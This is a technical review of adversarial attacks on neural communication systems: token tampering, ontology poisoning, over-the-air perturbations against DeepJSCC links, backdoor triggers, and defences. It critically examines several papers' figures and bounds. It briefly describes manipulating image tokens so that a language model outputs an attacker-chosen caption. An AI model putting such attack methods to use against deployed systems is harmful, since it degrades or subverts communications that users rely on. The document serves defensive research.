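Encryption without an authentication tag doesn't stop an attacker from changing the tokens, for the same reason that it failed in WEP. With a keystream like WEP's, an attacker who can't read the tokens can't choose what they become, but flipping any encrypted bit still gives the receiver a valid token, and the decoder raises no error. An attacker who already has the original picture can compute its tokens with the public encoder and then change the encrypted picture from a cat to a tiger.

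Some real links lack integrity protection. Rupprecht (2020) calls it the only valid countermeasure to two known attacks on mobile user data, and reports that 5G devices must support it at full speed from Release 16 of the standard. However, the specification text in itecspec's *5 Security requirements and features* makes its use between the phone and the base station optional. In *Designing 6G security*, Ericsson expects authenticated encryption on the radio interface from the first 6G release, and 3GPP's *TR 33.771 V0.01.01* (2025), a draft study from the mobile standards body, covers user data as well as signalling. Radio protection would still end at the base station, so the sender and receiver need a tag that covers the whole route to stop an attacker further along the path.

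### When a valid tag is not enough

An attacker who controls the sender's device can get a valid tag for the tiger. One who controls the receiver can ignore the tag or replace the picture after the check.

A single tag over the full token sequence fails if a relay has to change the tokens. One-D-Piece allows longer or shorter sequences, so a relay might shorten one to fit a slow link. The sender can allow for this by tagging several permitted lengths separately. But if the relay converts one codec's tokens into another's, the sender's tag can't cover the new tokens. The relay then has to tag them with its own key, and the receiver has to trust it not to change what the image shows.

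An attacker can also alter the picture before the sender computes the tokens. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adjusts the pixels to push the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions. Rounding to the codebook did not prevent the attack, which moved vectors far enough to change their tokens. The attacker needed access to the encoder but not to the codebook or the system that later used the tokens.

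Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked complete classifiers built on tokenizers. These are average accuracies for UniTok, another tokenizer, on three collections of photographs:

| UniTok encoder | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |

Their adversarial training teaches the encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors as the original, so it needs no labels and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. It helps a lot, but at the larger attack budget half the pictures still get the wrong label.

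An attack that causes a wrong label doesn't always ruin the decoded picture. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues decoded the attacked tokens, TiTok's pictures were the most distorted, while those from FlexTok, a third tokenizer, still showed clearly recognisable subjects. By matching a picture's tokens to those of a target picture, the researchers also made a language model give a caption of their choice. This resembles the collisions in neural codecs, and a MAC check would also pass here.

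### Changing the context instead of the message

If an attacker changes the receiver's copy of the codebook, an untouched and correctly tagged message will decode to something else. Chen and colleagues recommend authenticating codebook updates, checking version numbers and blocking rollbacks to old versions.

In some semantic communication systems, the sender and receiver also share an ontology, a database of facts they use to interpret messages. It stores each fact as a triple, such as "stop sign, requires, stopping". Tahenni, Ouameur and colleagues (2026), in *AI driven semantic protocol attacks on 6G*, simulated an attacker who replaces up to 15% of the triples in an ontology of 48,200. That is as many as 7,230 false triples, which is a lot to insert unnoticed.

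They combined this with two other attacks. One slightly perturbs the encoder's input, and the other adds noise to the reward signal that a learning system uses to choose routes through the network. Together, the three attacks had these effects on simulated speech transmission:

| Channel | Bit error rate | PESQ speech quality | Signal-to-distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random noise | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 → 1.8 | 24.5 → 11.2 dB |
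| Fading from many reflections | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ → 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 → 1.3 | 19.8 → 7.4 dB |
| Fading with a strong direct path | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 → 2.1 | 22.3 → 14.6 dB |

Tahenni and colleagues report that the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by at most 12.4 decibels, but their own results for plain random noise include a drop of 13.3 decibels.

No undefended result is reported for ontology poisoning alone, so it is unclear how much of the damage the false triples caused. The rise in bit errors is especially hard to attribute to them, since a false fact in a database doesn't flip bits on a radio channel. PESQ is also a poor measure of this attack, because a receiver with a poisoned ontology could reproduce every word clearly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

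Their tests of the defence indirectly suggest that the false triples caused less of the measured damage than the perturbed input. On the channel with many reflections, the filter that removes false triples raised PESQ only from 1.3 to 1.4 when used alone, while a component that repairs the encoded speech raised it to 2.3. When that component and an attack detector were already in use, adding the filter raised PESQ from 2.8 to 3.0.

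With the full defence running, ontology poisoning alone left PESQ at 3.2, compared with 3.9 without an attack. The attacker then gave the false triples confidence scores just high enough to pass the first filter, and PESQ fell to 2.8. The defence caught 79.3% of these triples, which would leave about 1,500 at the full poisoning rate.

A signature on the ontology, like one on a model file, stops only attackers who don't have the signing key. Tahenni and colleagues assume the attacker has compromised the server that distributes the ontology, and that server may also hold the key. Comparing hashes doesn't help either if sender and receiver have both accepted the same poisoned update. Zhang and colleagues note that such an update can bias both ends, since the sender uses the shared knowledge to decide what to leave out and the receiver uses it to fill the gaps. To detect the false triples, at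 least one end would have to check new entries against a source the server doesn't control.

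## Images sent over a learned radio link

A message authentication code (MAC) can detect replaced image tokens, but a DeepJSCC link sends images as continuous radio symbols, so there are no bits for the MAC to protect.

### From pixels to radio symbols

A conventional transmitter compresses a picture into bits, adds an error-correcting code and turns the result into radio symbols. Each symbol is a complex number, and its two parts set the strengths of two carrier waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The transmitter picks each symbol from a small agreed set called a constellation. The QPSK constellation, for example, has four symbols, so each one carries two bits.

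Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*, replaced all three steps with one neural network, and the receiver's reverse steps with another. The encoder turns the n pixel values of a picture x directly into k symbols:

```
u  = encoder(x)
z  = √(kP) · u / ‖u‖
y  = h · z + noise
x′ = decoder(y)
```

The second line scales the symbols so that their average power is P. The channel then multiplies them by a gain h, which varies on a fading channel and is 1 otherwise, and adds noise. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an encoder with k/n = 1/12 would send 256 symbols. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues trained the two networks together, with a simulated channel between them, to minimise the mean squared error.

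The main attraction of such a link is that the picture degrades gradually as reception gets worse. A symbol can reliably carry at most log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the signal's power divided by the noise power. Suppose a designer chooses a conventional code that carries three bits per symbol, which requires S to be at least 7, or about 8.5 decibels. At 10 decibels a good code works, and at 20 decibels the picture is no better, because the compressed file is the same. At 8 decibels no code can carry three bits per symbol reliably, and the receiver may lose the whole picture. Engineers call this the cliff effect. With DeepJSCC, more noise moves each symbol a little further from its original value, and the picture becomes a little worse.

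In simulations, DeepJSCC produced better images than JPEG or JPEG2000 with an ideal error-correcting code when the signal was weak and few symbols were available. On a slowly fading channel, it did better at every signal strength and number of symbols that Bourtsoulatze and colleagues tested.

Sending images over a learned radio link means giving up the CRC. Computing one over the finished picture instead wouldn't help, because the decoder's output doesn't exactly match the original even when reception is good.

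If an attacker transmits a signal δ at the same time, the receiver gets

y = h · z + hₐ · δ + noise

where hₐ is the gain of the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Researchers usually state the strength of the attack as the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which compares the power of the two signals where they arrive. At −20 decibels the attacker's signal has 1% of the legitimate signal's power, at −10 decibels it has 10%, and at −4 decibels about 40%.

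### An early experiment with handwritten digits

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, attacked a small system of this kind. Its encoder turned each 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection into a signal that took 40 uses of the channel. The simulated channel added plain random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, so the signal was about three times as strong as the noise. At the receiver, a classifier identified the digit from the reconstructed picture.

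They trained the link to reproduce the picture and keep it readable by the classifier, then retrained the classifier on the reconstructed pictures, and repeated both steps for several rounds. The retraining matters because a classifier trained only on clean digits would make mistakes on noisy ones even without an attack.

All the attacks used the fast gradient sign method with full access to the networks. When Sagduyu and colleagues altered the picture before it reached the encoder, with a perturbation strength of 0.3, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.11, where guessing among ten digits would give about 0.10. This result shows little about radio links, because Goodfellow and colleagues had reduced an ordinary digit classifier to about the same accuracy without one.

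The attack on the decoder's input is more relevant. Sagduyu and colleagues computed the gradient through the decoder and the classifier, and added the perturbation to the received signal. The perturbation cut accuracy sharply even when it was weak compared with the noise, while random interference had to be much stronger than the noise to reduce accuracy similarly. A combined attack, which also altered the picture with a strength of 0.1, needed the least radio power. They plot these results but don't give the values in the text. They describe the attack as "over the air", but they didn't use a radio.

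This attack would be hard for a real attacker to repeat because the gradient depends on the incoming signal. The attacker would have to know that signal in advance, have a copy of both networks, and transmit the perturbation so that it lines up with the signal at the receiver.

### Was the distortion small?

Sagduyu and colleagues report that an attack of strength 0.3 raised the mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.09, a nearly fivefold increase. Without an attack, the error was only 0.026 even when the noise was as strong as the signal. They nonetheless call 0.09 a small distortion and conclude that the attack damages the meaning much more than the picture.

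The variation in the pictures themselves is a better yardstick. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, MNIST's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so their variance is about 0.095. A receiver that ignored the signal and always output a flat grey at the collection's average brightness would therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.095. One that always output the average of all the digit images would do slightly better. By this measure, the attacked link was hardly more accurate than one that transmitted nothing.

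A squared error of 0.09 doesn't prove that the digits were unreadable, because a link that delivered the altered picture perfectly would have produced about the same error. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by the full strength of the attack, here 0.3, and 0.3² is 0.09. The error would have been somewhat lower if the software had cut off pixel values outside the permitted range. People can often read a digit through a strong pattern of noise, so asking a few viewers to read the received images would have been more informative than the squared error. On readability, the paper states only that the received images "may look similar" to the originals.

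### Attackers who know less

Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, trained a generator network that turns a random number into an interfering signal without any information about the picture being sent. The training rewards the generator when the receiver misclassifies one chosen kind of picture and penalises it for errors on the others. Another term in the training objective favours a different signal each time, which makes the attack harder to recognise. The attacker still needs a copy of the target system for the training.

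On a simulated fading channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the attack at −4 decibels reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 17 percentage points for MNIST, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for ten classes of ImageNet. Accuracy on other classes fell by less than 10 points. In a separate test, the generator learned to make the receiver assign every picture to one class, and at some attack strengths it succeeded every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

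The reconstructed pictures lost little quality in the attack on a single class, which is good evidence that a radio attack can change a label without ruining the picture. Nan and colleagues also call the attack signal imperceptible and compare it to natural noise, which is less convincing. At these settings, the noise has 10% of the transmitted signal's power and the attack has 40%. Together they have five times the power of the noise alone, and a receiver that monitors its noise level could notice the increase.

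In *Boosting Physical Layer Black-Box Attacks with Semantic Adversaries in Semantic Communications*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker had no copy of the target system and could only submit pictures and see the resulting labels. Their method, SemBLK, uses a limited number of these queries to train a substitute for the encoder, then uses the substitute to train a generator of interfering signals. When they put the substitute into the real system, accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the original encoder. A substitute trained with only 1,000 original pictures and 9,000 artificial variations gave 80%.

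They simulated attacks both on the picture before encoding and on the radio signal. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Added to the picture | Added to the radio signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 14% | 66% |
| PGD | 6% | 75% |
| ATN, a trained attack network | 28% | 72% |
| SemBLK | 9% | 49% |

Every method was much less effective when applied to the radio signal than to the picture, although the radio attacks did no less damage to the pictures. SemBLK reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 25.2 decibels to about 23 whether it was applied to the signal or the picture, and PGD reduced it further over the radio. The perturbation in the picture was better aimed at the classifier. PGD is usually stronger than the one-step method but did worse over the radio, so a better-tuned attack on the signal might narrow the gap.

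In Li and colleagues' training formula, the generator takes the transmitted symbols as input. If it also needs them during an attack, the attacker has to receive the signal, compute a perturbation and transmit it before the signal has finished arriving.

### Tests on radio equipment

Simulations tend to assume that the attacker's signal arrives exactly in step with the legitimate one. If it arrives rotated by an angle φ, then for a small perturbation the change in the decoder's loss is approximately

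change in loss ≈ A · cos φ

where A is the change with perfect alignment. A signal that arrives half a cycle out of step lowers the loss by as much as an aligned one would have raised it. Over random angles the average is zero. An attacker who can't control the phase therefore can't rely on the gradient alone, as the fast gradient sign method does, and has to find a signal that exploits the decoder's non-linear behaviour.

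In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a generator of attack signals. They gave the signals random delays and phases, shuffled them across the frequencies of the radio channel, and varied the constellation and the amount of compression. The attacker knows the general type of neural network and the published radio standard, but has no access to the target network or its output. The generator therefore learns from substitute networks, which carry images, video, speech and text because the attacker doesn't know which of these the victim is sending.

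Chang and colleagues then built the link from software-defined radios, which are general-purpose radios controlled by a program. The sender and receiver communicated at 2.4 gigahertz, which Wi-Fi also uses, and a third radio transmitted the attack. They tested layouts with and without a line of sight between sender and receiver. The attack's strength ranged from −20 to −10 decibels, much lower than in Nan and colleagues' main tests.

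The peak signal-to-noise ratio of the received images fell by up to 8.04 decibels, which corresponds to a more than sixfold increase in mean squared error. A universal perturbation trained without regard to timing, protocol or type of content did up to 5.68 decibels less damage. The images were visibly noisy, so this is better evidence of reduced picture quality than of changed meaning. A test with three video classifiers and one model that recognises events from sound and pictures together provides better evidence of changed meaning. The attack changed their answers 81.6% of the time on average, only slightly less often than an attack with full knowledge of the classifier.

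*DeepGuard* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes studies of adversarial attacks on DeepJSCC, including Magmaw, as "primarily limited to numerical simulations". This is true of most of the field, including the attacks by Sagduyu, Nan, Li and their colleagues, but it appears to be wrong about Magmaw, since Chang and colleagues specify the radios, the frequency and the antenna positions. An earlier paper, *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), also reports that adversarial signals stayed effective when broadcast over a real channel.

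As Chi and colleagues point out, an attacker still has to choose a transmission power without knowing how strongly the legitimate signal reaches the receiver. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the received power by 6 decibels. An attacker who aims for −10 decibels but misjudges the sender's distance by a factor of two will end up at −4 decibels, which is easier to notice, or −16 decibels, which does less damage.

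### Would a CRC notice the attack?

Zhang and colleagues give no source for their claim that attacks over the channel can leave CRC checks "largely unaffected", although they cite several attack studies just before and after it. The experiments described above don't test it. They measure image quality, classifier accuracy and similar scores for speech and text, and none lists CRC results among its metrics.

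The claim is hard to believe for a receiver that first recovers bits and then gives only those bits to a neural decoder. If the CRC passes, the bits are almost certainly the ones the sender transmitted, so the decoder gets the same input as it would without the attack and produces the same output. Interference can change the result only if it changes some bits, or if the decoder also uses other information from the signal, such as an estimate of channel quality.

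The links in the Magmaw experiments fall between this case and pure DeepJSCC. The sender moves each of the encoder's symbols to the nearest point of a standard constellation, and the receiver does the same with each received symbol. Constellation points correspond to bits, so a designer could compute a CRC over those bits. An attack changes the decoder's input only if it makes the receiver choose a different point for at least one symbol.

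How easily an attack can do that depends on how closely the points are packed. If the signal has an average power of 1 and uses every point equally often, an attack at −10 decibels moves a typical symbol by about 0.32. This is the distance from a point to the edge of its region:

| Constellation | Bits per symbol | Distance to the nearest edge |
|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 2 | 0.71 |
| 16-QAM | 4 | 0.32 |
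| 64-QAM | 6 | 0.15 |

Against 64-QAM, the attack would change many symbols, and a CRC over them would fail. The CRC would also fail without an attack, because this kind of link has no separate error-correcting code. With 16-QAM and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, ordinary noise moves about 22% of symbols to the wrong point, so a picture of 256 symbols would practically never arrive without an error. The attack would therefore not change the CRC result, and the CRC could not be used to detect it.

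The decoder tolerates these errors because it learned to work with them. Chang and colleagues found that links using 64-QAM were slightly more robust than the others, even though an attack can change their symbols more easily. One likely reason is that a wrong point in a dense constellation is usually close to the right one, so the decoder receives nearly the same value.

Zhang and colleagues' claim is most plausible for a packet with a digital header and an analogue picture. The header could have a CRC and an error-correcting code strong enough to withstand a weak attack, so the receiver would accept the packet. Chang and colleagues assume something like this when they suggest that an attacker could pick out a victim by reading the device address in its packets. But because the CRC covers only the header, passing it is no evidence that the picture arrived as sent. To test the claim, researchers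 would have to record the CRC result and the receiver's interpretation for the same packets, with and without the attack.

### Defences

Adversarial training can work well when the defender knows what the attack will look like. Nan and colleagues took an ordinarily trained link and trained it further with a method they call SemMixed. They left half the batches of pictures unattacked and added signals to the rest from either their own generator or an older one called PGM, which attacks all pictures alike. Under attack, the hardened link classified nearly 100% of MNIST digits correctly, about as many as an ordinary link does with no attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 5% lower than without an attack. When they trained against only one generator, the link did not protect picture quality well against the other. The combined training did well against both, but it was tested on the same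 two kinds of attack used in training.

Chang and colleagues gave the defender less information and got much worse results. Their defender knew the design of the attacker's generator and how it was trained, but had to train a separate copy, which ended up with different weights. Adversarial training with this copy did not stop the attack, and it made the link perform worse without an attack.

They also tried having the receiver generate its own guess at the interfering signal and subtract it. This made the pictures worse and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by a further 3.6% on average. The reason is simple if the guess g is unrelated to the real signal δ:

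average of ‖δ − g‖² = average of ‖δ‖² + average of ‖g‖²

The two powers add up. If they are equal, subtracting a bad guess doubles the power of the interference.

Detecting the attack was hardly easier. Chang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones and measured how often it gave the attacked signal of a pair the higher score. It did so 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even after further training on signals received during attacks. When they left out the part of the generator's training that rewards stealth, a detector caught about 75% of attacked signals. The attack is therefore hard to detect because the attacker trained it to be, and testing a detector only on older attacks would greatly overstate how well it works.

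Measuring the noise level is a cruder defence, but it limits how strong a hidden attack can be. On a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, an attack at −10 decibels relative to the signal doubles the apparent noise, which a receiver with a stable channel could notice. An attack at −20 decibels raises it by a tenth, or 0.4 decibels, and moving the receiver slightly could easily cause a larger change.

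Secrecy doesn't prevent these attacks either. In another test, Chang and colleagues attacked a link that encrypted its images, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio still fell by up to 5.88 decibels. Encryption prevents an outsider from seeing the picture, but anyone within range can still add energy to the signal. DeepGuard, which Chi and colleagues designed against eavesdroppers, has the same limit. It alters the preamble, a known sequence at the start of each transmission that the receiver uses to measure the channel, in a way that only the legitimate devices know. In tests with real radios, this lowered the quality of an eavesdropper's picture by as much as 29 decibels compared with the legitimate receiver's, but it doesn't authenticate the symbols that follow the preamble.

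An attacker with access to the training data could also plant a backdoor. Sagduyu and colleagues describe, but do not test, an attack that adds a trigger, such as a phase shift in the radio signal, to some training examples and gives them false labels. The trained system would make the attacker's chosen mistake whenever the trigger appeared but work normally on other signals, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. Because radio channels naturally shift the phase of signals, certain reception conditions might set off a phase-shift backdoor without anyone transmitting an attack. Many receivers would remove a simple phase shift, however, because they measure the channel's phase shift from known pilot symbols and correct for it. The attacker would need a trigger that survives this correction, such as a shift that affects the picture's symbols but not the pilots.

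## Attack power needed against learned and classical links

Most studies that attack DeepJSCC test only the learned link, so they can't show whether it is easier to disrupt than the conventional link it would replace. Many researchers have assumed that it is, because small chosen changes fool other neural networks so easily. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, attacked both kinds of link and found the opposite. In their simulations the learned link withstood about 14 times as much attack power when sending pictures, and about 16 times as much on a second task. (They are a different team from Zhang, Liang and colleagues, who wrote the survey of AI defences.)

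### The two links and the attacks on them

Both links sent each CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, as 768 radio symbols with an average power of 1. The conventional link compressed each picture with BPG, a modern image format, and protected the file with an LDPC code. The learned link used DeepJSCC with convolutional networks.

The attacker knows everything about the link and sees the received signal, including its noise, before choosing the interference. No real attacker could do this in time, but the advantage is the same against the learned and classical links. Zhang, Shao and colleagues looked for the smallest attack power that lowers the picture's peak signal-to-noise ratio to 15 decibels.

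An LDPC code consists of many parity checks, each requiring a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with a guess for each bit and a confidence level for that guess. In belief propagation, the usual decoding method, the decoder repeatedly passes estimates between the bits and the checks to revise its guesses. It stops when every check holds. If some checks still fail after a set number of rounds, it reports a failure.

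Some bits matter more to this process than others, so the attack scores each bit by how many others it can influence through a shared check, how many short loops of bits and checks it belongs to, and how weakly the checks constrain it. It then pushes every symbol towards the point where the receiver can't tell a 0 from a 1, and continues until decoding fails. The highest-scoring bits get steps ten times the usual size. Without these larger steps, the attack needed more power.

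The attack on the learned link is simpler. It is a version of PGD, the many-step gradient attack, that increases the error in the picture and stops at 15 decibels.

| Task | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attack power, conventional link | Attack power, learned link |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 12 dB | 0.0075 | 0.11 |
| Channel-state feedback | 10 dB | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The paper defines attack power as a total over the transmission, but these values are presumably averages per symbol. A total of 0.0075 would be less than a six-thousandth of the channel noise energy, too little to matter. If the values are averages, the attacker needs the energy of about six of the picture's 768 symbols to break the conventional link, and of 84 symbols to ruin the learned link's picture. The attack on the conventional link would also be harder to notice, since it raises the apparent noise level by only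 0.5 decibels, compared with 4.4 for the attack on the learned link.

In the second task, a phone tells a base station how its radio channel is behaving so that the base station can aim its signal. The comparison between the learned and conventional links is less reliable here because they may not have used equal bandwidth. The learned link used 256 symbols. The conventional link sent 256 coefficients of 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits. Even with the densest combination listed, 16-QAM with a rate-5/6 code, it would need about 615 symbols.

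The picture result is stronger because the learned link needed more attack power at every signal strength tested, and each link faced an attack designed for it. Each attack also needed less power than an alternative. On the conventional link, an attack that learned by trial and error where to add noise needed a power of 0.022, about three times as much as the structural attack. On the learned link, an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's image attack needed more power than the simple gradient method. But the structural and gradient attacks may not be the best possible, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller than 14.

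### A lower bound from smoothness

Zhang, Shao and colleagues attribute the result to the smoothness of the learned decoder. They measure smoothness by the decoder's Lipschitz constant G, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If G is small, a weak attack signal can't change the decoded picture much.

Let x be the picture, r the received signal, s the attack and g the decoder. The error under attack is at most the error without it plus whatever the attack adds:

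‖g(r + s) − x‖ ≤ ‖g(r) − x‖ + ‖g(r + s) − g(r)‖ ≤ √D₀ + G‖s‖

Here D₀ is the squared error from channel noise alone. To reach a target error D*, the attacker therefore needs G‖s‖ to be at least √D* − √D₀.

The noise has variance σ² on each of N symbols, so its expected squared length is Nσ². If the decoder would reproduce the picture perfectly without noise, then D₀ is at most G²Nσ². Substituting this gives

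total attack power ≥ (√D* / G − √(Nσ²))²

as long as the expression in brackets is positive. For the picture task at 12 decibels, the numbers are:

```
target error    D*  = 3,072 × 10^(−1.5) = 97.1    square root 9.86
channel noise   Nσ² = 768 × 10^(−1.2)   = 48.5    square root 6.96

G = 0.5     (19.71 − 6.96)² / 768 = 0.21 per symbol
G = 1       (9.86 − 6.96)² / 768  = 0.011 per symbol
G = 1.42    (6.96 − 6.96)² / 768  = 0
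```

Doubling G from 0.5 to 1 cuts the guaranteed minimum attack power by a factor of about 19. Above G = 1.42, the bound gives no guarantee. The published theorem omits the condition that the bracket must be positive, and squaring hides the omission by making a negative bracket positive. Without that condition, the formula would guarantee about 0.063 per symbol for a decoder with a very large G, more than for one with G = 1.

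The assumption of perfect noiseless reconstruction is also false, because 768 numbers can't preserve every detail of 3,072, but the error has little effect here. If the link reaches 30 decibels without noise, the guarantee at G = 1 falls from 0.011 to about 0.009 under the paper's linear approximation.

### Does training with noise make G small?

The paper gives no value of G for either task, but its experiment rules out the smallest values. An attack of 0.11 per symbol reached the target, so the bound can't exceed 0.11 and G must be at least 0.61. If the unattacked link delivered pictures at 30 decibels, G must be at least 0.88. Neither figure provides a guarantee, because that requires an upper limit on G.

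*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to get lower and upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope found near real data gives a lower bound, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, though often a loose one.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues argue that training with channel noise forces G to be small. Close to a given signal, the decoder magnifies changes by different factors g₁, g₂, … in different directions, and the error caused by noise is approximately

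D₀ ≈ σ² (g₁² + g₂² + …)

Training lowers this sum, but an attacker needs only the direction with the largest factor. Suppose noise alone limits the link to 30 decibels, so that the squares of the factors add up to about 49. If that sum is spread evenly over 768 directions, each factor is about 0.25. If one direction accounts for the whole sum, its factor is 7. Both decoders perform equally well under random noise, but the attacker needs only 1/768 of the power to cause the same change in the uneven one. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) likewise notes that a training penalty on all the factors together controls the largest only indirectly.

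The argument is still partly right. Training with noise limits the sum of the squared magnification factors, and no single square can exceed that sum, so the training rules out extreme magnification. Most image classifiers have no such limit. In this example, however, the limit guarantees only that the largest factor is typically no more than about 7, and the bound stops working at 1.42.

Networks that remove noise from photographs offer a rough comparison, since they also learn from noisy examples. *Equivariant plug-and-play image reconstruction* (2023) measured the local magnification of five such networks. The four ordinary ones averaged between 1.44 and 6.28, and one designed to stay near 1 averaged 1.06. Magnification factors for photographs and radio symbols aren't directly comparable, but these results show that a network trained on noisy examples can still have a fairly large factor.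 *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* (2022) found that such networks fail to remove noise chosen to defeat them and sometimes add strange artefacts.

### Comparing the two bounds

For the conventional link, Zhang, Shao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the attack power needed. The attacker simply adds random noise until the channel can no longer carry enough information to describe the picture with an error below D*. This takes at most

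Nσ² · [ η / ((MΘ/D*)^(M/N) − 1) − 1 ]

where η is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, M is the number of pixel values and Θ is the entropy power of the source. Entropy power measures unpredictability: it is the variance of Gaussian noise that would be as hard to predict as the pictures are. The paper concludes that the learned link is more robust whenever its lower bound exceeds this upper bound.

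That condition cannot support the paper's conclusion. The upper bound comes from Shannon's limit on how much information a channel can carry, which applies to every transmitter and receiver, including neural networks. Random noise that forces the conventional link to an error of D* forces the learned link to an error of at least D*. The upper bound therefore applies to both links, and a valid lower bound for the learned link can never exceed it.

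The paper also misreads the case in which D* is larger than MΘ, where the formula gives a negative number. The paper concludes that the conventional link can't reach the target even without an attack because it would need to send too much information, but tolerating a larger error means sending less information. With a Gaussian source, a receiver that always outputs the average picture has an error of exactly MΘ without receiving anything. For other sources, the formula gives no useful information when D* is larger than MΘ.

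The picture experiment falls into this case. The best statistical models can compress CIFAR-10 pictures losslessly to about three bits per pixel value, so the pictures' entropy power is at most about 0.00006 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The target error is 0.032, more than 500 times larger. The theory therefore doesn't predict which link should do better, and any evidence for the learned link has to come from the experiments.

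### Weak spots in LDPC codes

The experiments show that an LDPC decoder can be much weaker against targeted interference than against random noise. Zhang, Shao and colleagues say they are the first to exploit the structure of these codes in an attack, and that the behaviour of codes under targeted interference is almost entirely unexplored. Coding theorists had studied the underlying weakness about twenty years earlier for a different purpose.

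Stepanov, Chernyak and colleagues wanted to predict decoding errors that are too rare to wait for, such as those in hard drives, so in *Diagnosis of weaknesses in modern error correction codes* they searched for the smallest noise that would cause one. Their code had 155 bits, sent as +1 or −1, and the decoder ran for four rounds. The smallest noise they found had a squared length of 10.08 and touched only 12 bits. An ideal decoder would have withstood any noise with a squared length below 20, about twice the level at which the practical decoder failed. Noise with the same squared length spread randomly over all 155 bits would be mild, about 12 decibels below the signal.

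This also makes the newer result more plausible. QPSK divides each symbol's power between two bits, so a squared length of 10.08 becomes 5.04 when the symbols have a power of 1. The attack on the conventional picture link used about 5.8 in total. The two results are similar in size, though the close agreement is partly luck because the codes are different and channel noise helped the newer attack.

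*The ADMM penalized decoder for LDPC codes* (2014) describes similar searches for other decoders, and *Analysis and Design of Spatially Coupled LDPC Codes for Pulsed-Jamming-Resilient Space Telemetry* (2026) is part of a long line of work on codes that resist jamming. The jammers in this work usually don't tailor their signal to each received word, so it doesn't address the new attack.

It is unclear how well the attack would work on the codes in real phones and routers. The paper says only that its code is regular (every bit takes part in the same number of checks), while 5G uses irregular codes. The attack's scores also give weight to loops of two bits and two checks, which designers of practical codes usually avoid. The 0.0075 figure comes from a rate-5/6 code, in which only one bit in six is redundant. A designer who expected attacks could compress the picture more and use the freed space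 for a stronger code, especially if a picture at 15 decibels were good enough.

### Evidence from other learned systems

Sadeghi and Larsson reached the opposite conclusion in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019). Their learned link sent four-bit messages in seven channel uses. Without an attack, such a link makes about as many errors as a conventional one using the Hamming (7,4) code, which turns four bits into seven. When the attacker's signal had a quarter of the legitimate signal's power, the conventional link made fewer errors than the learned one.

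The attack was designed for neural networks, so it was bound to work better against the learned link. But the conventional link also did better under plain random jamming, which favours neither design. The two results can both be right, because the Hamming code is small enough for ideal decoding and so lacks the weaknesses of belief propagation that the newer attack exploits. A link that classifies four-bit messages may also behave very differently from one that reproduces pictures.

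Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, kept the conventional codes and replaced only the decoder with a neural network trained on noisy signals. At the strongest signal they tested, CrossMPT, one such decoder, failed on one block in 50,000 without an attack when using a short LDPC code. A small chosen perturbation raised this to one in 26. On a longer code, perturbations designed for another neural decoder raised CrossMPT's failure rate from one in 17,000 to one in 55. The same perturbations raised the failure rate of belief propagation, a classical decoder, only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000.

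This is evidence that training with noise isn't enough to make a decoder robust. It is weaker evidence that belief propagation is safe, because Lei and colleagues didn't design any perturbations for it. The size of their perturbations is also unclear. They describe the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy, but their formula gives a millionth. Random noise at either level should make almost no difference, but in their control test, random perturbations of the same size made CrossMPT fail five times as often with the short code.

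No direct reply to the comparison by Zhang, Shao and colleagues seems to have appeared by December 2026, but researchers still report successful attacks on learned links. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary algorithms to find interfering signals that made such links much less reliable. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) reports that an undefended DeepJSCC link is vulnerable to altered source images even when the signal is strong, and that training on altered images gives limited protection against attacks on the radio signal. These results are compatible with the comparison, because a learned link can be vulnerable to attack and still be harder to break than a conventional one.

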